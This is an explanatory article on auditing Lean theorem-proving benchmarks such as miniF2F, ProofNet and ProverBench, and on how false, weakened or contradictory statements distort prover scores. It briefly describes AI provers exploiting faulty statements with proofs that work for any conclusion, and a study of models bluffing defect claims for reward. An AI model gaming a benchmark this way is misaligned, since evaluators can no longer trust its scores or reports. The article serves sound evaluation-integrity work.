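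An audit of axioms cannot detect a proof that derives `False` from a hypothesis, because such a proof needs no unusual axiom. It would therefore pass the checks that Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu ran in *ProofGate* on 438 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. They found no `sorry` in any of the proofs. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs passed the strictest axiom check, and the other 11 Kimina proofs relied on compiled code.

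Goal replacement would be a better test, and running it on the released proofs would give a lower bound on the number of vacuous successes. But it requires the proofs, which are not always available. Yang and colleagues found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

### Thirteen versions of five benchmarks

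Ammanamanchi and colleagues published the broadest audit at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They audited the benchmarks rather than the proofs, and reported 4,833 findings in 13 versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Of these findings, 398 have a machine-checkable certificate.

The 10,318 problems in all versions produced 4,833 findings, or about 47 per 100 problems. This is not an error rate, because many findings are warnings about operations that could cause trouble, such as a division whose divisor might be 0. When the team checked 55 warnings by hand, 42 were genuine and 13 were false alarms. One problem can also produce several findings, and ProverBench has 370 findings for 325 problems.

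The same problem can also appear in several versions of a benchmark. FormalMath's "lite" edition is a selection of 425 problems from the full set of 5,560, and miniF2F appears in seven versions. Two of the miniF2F versions contain identical statements, divided differently into training and test sets, so the total counts each of their 74 findings twice. The table below omits one of these two versions.

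| Version of miniF2F | Problems | Findings | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| The same version after later corrections | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| Kimina team's test set | 244 | 37 | 1 |
| Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F-v2, simplified | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F-v2, competition | 488 | 193 | 8 |

From the first row to the second, the number of findings rose while the number with a certificate fell by more than half. Counting findings is therefore a poor way to judge whether a benchmark has improved. Counting certificates is more informative, but it covers only the faults that these checkers can prove.

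Custom axioms account for 199 findings, all in ProverBench. One file can declare several axioms, as the problem about T does, so this count doesn't mean that 199 problems are defective. These findings also appear to make up half of the 398 with a certificate, since ProverBench has 208 in total. For an axiom, the certificate establishes only that the file declares it, not that it contradicts anything, and some of the axioms are true.

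The automatic checkers can miss many faulty statements. *Ground False*, an audit that combined Lean checks, a language model and human review, found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements (28%) were false. Another 100 were not false but differed from the original problem, bringing the unfaithful total to 204 (56%). On a version of the same benchmark, the checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues had produced five findings with a certificate.

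The 104 false statements are not vacuous, because each has a counterexample. Any statements with contradictory hypotheses would be among the other 100, along with those that are too weak or about something else. The same audit procedure found that the share of unfaithful statements in six other benchmarks ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. *Ground False* attributes most of this variation to how the benchmarks' creators selected and reviewed their problems.

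### Effects on scores

False statements lower a prover's score. If 104 of 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover can prove at most 263, or 72%.

The 20 unprovable statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand show this effect on a small scale. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score rose from 0 to 3 of 20, and Kimina-Prover-8B's rose from 0 to 2. The experiment does not measure how much contradictory hypotheses raise scores, because none of the original statements was vacuous. Measuring that would require running the provers on vacuous theorems, repairing the hypotheses and running the provers again.

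Evidence for inflated scores comes mainly from statements that are too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers solved fewer problems after researchers repaired weakened statements in ProofNet. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found a larger effect in tests that started from the English problems, with one model translating each problem into Lean and a second trying to prove the translation. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements, including 16 that had been unprovable, and compared results on the old and new versions.

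With Kimina's translator and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the system scored 69.7% on the original test set when every accepted proof counted, and 40.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems did not count. On the simplified version of the corrected benchmark, the two scores were 63.5% and 60.2%. The gap shrank from 29.5 percentage points to 3.3 because far fewer accepted proofs were for problems easier than the original. Contradictory hypotheses could have contributed to the larger gap, but Ospanov and colleagues do not count them separately.

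False statements lower a prover's overall score and weakened ones raise it. Two versions of a benchmark can therefore give similar scores even though the prover has solved different problems for different reasons. Comparing results problem by problem would reveal this.

### Rules for releasing a benchmark

The simplest rule is to ban custom axioms from benchmark files. It would have prevented the contradiction about T and every similar problem in ProverBench. An automatic check can enforce it, and Lean's `comparator` tool already rejects solutions that use axioms outside an approved list. The rule doesn't help with mathd_algebra_275, which declares no axioms.

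Hypotheses need their own checks before release. `norm_num at h` exposes the bad exponent immediately, so it is worth running a few such commands on every theorem, even if they miss harder cases. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes a more thorough procedure, used to correct ProofNet. The team read every statement, ran an AI prover on the benchmark and inspected the proofs for signs that the prover had exploited a fault. They also searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. After three rounds, they had found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries.

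*Ground False* later found 204 unfaithful statements in almost the same collection, 86 more than the earlier team found. The difference shows that reviewers can disagree widely about how many entries in one benchmark need correction. The earlier team did not necessarily miss 86 errors, because the audits may have used different versions and standards.

Newer language models can help with the review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements from research papers, which people formalized and reviewed by hand. The team then ran Claude Fable 5 on each file, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and then Claude Fable 5 again. The models found mistakes in the formalization of 11 papers. For another seven, they found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team reviewed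 these reports and fixed the problems before release.

Passing the automatic checks is still weak evidence that a statement is right. When Che and colleagues tested their tool on statements with known labels, its warnings were usually correct, but it caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and had consistent hypotheses but did not match the original problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* uses goal replacement as a release check on existing proofs and withdraws a theorem's "verified" status if the check flags it. lean-eval's public *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* reviews every proposed problem before adding it to a later release.

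### Corrections and versions

Errors will remain after any review, so benchmark maintainers need a way to publish corrections. FormalConjectures had 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes to faulty formalizations. In the ProverBench discussion, Eric Wieser argued that maintainers should choose between a fixed collection, which may not match the original competition problems, and one that they keep correcting. Auguste Poiroux preferred the second option and proposed that leaderboards add a version column.

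Correcting a benchmark without giving it a new version number can make scores harder to compare. The Meituan team checked benchmark statements against their sources and replaced faulty ones with translations by its own model. This probably removed some impossible problems, but the model was then tested partly on statements it had written. Many of the competing scores in the same table came from other reports, which may have used the original statements. A numbered release containing the replacements would let other teams run their provers on the same problems.

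Removing a faulty problem changes the score because it reduces the total number of problems. Google DeepMind evaluates its prover AlphaProof on a version of *MiniF2F* that has no known false statements and strengthens many weak ones. Maintainers have to look for vacuous theorems separately.

Anyone reporting a benchmark score should name the exact versions of the benchmark and of Lean, and publish the proofs. If somebody later discovers a contradictory hypothesis, readers can then subtract the affected proofs from the score, as they can for mathd_algebra_275. However, later models may train on published proofs and memorize the answers. Giving the proofs to an independent reviewer instead would reduce that risk.

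### Credit for reporting a defect

Under the usual scoring, a prover that finds contradictory hypotheses earns a point for using them to prove the theorem but nothing for reporting them, even though reporting them takes no extra mathematical work. For mathd_algebra_275, the same command proves both the original theorem and that its hypotheses contradict each other.

```
theorem defect (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) : False := by
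  norm_num at h
```

A benchmark could accept this as a separate kind of answer, as in the following scheme.

| Submission | Usual score | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that depends on the conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Proof that works for any conclusion | 1 | 0, and a person reviews the statement |
| Proof of `False` from the hypotheses, submitted as a defect report | 0 | 1 |
| Counterexample to the theorem | 0 | 1 |
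| Claim of a defect without a proof | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters because a model could otherwise call every difficult problem defective. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a related risk by training models with a reward for answering "derivable", whether or not the answer is true and without requiring a certificate. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. According to the paper, the closest existing reward for certified refutations is for Lean-verified counterexamples. Such a reward covers false theorems but not vacuous ones.

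Whether an answer gets credit also depends on the type of certificate a benchmark accepts. In the problem about four primes, the system that Breen and colleagues tested wrongly diagnosed the premises as contradictory. A benchmark that required a proof of `False` would have rejected that diagnosis. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 would have received credit on a benchmark that accepted counterexamples.

Under this scheme, a prover could still earn a point in the first row by using a contradiction, because goal replacement misses some vacuous proofs. Theorems that are meant to end in `False`, such as the irrationality of √2, would look like defects unless the benchmark marked them in advance. The benchmark should also count reports of faulty statements separately from solved problems, because finding faulty statements does not show that a prover can solve the intended problems.
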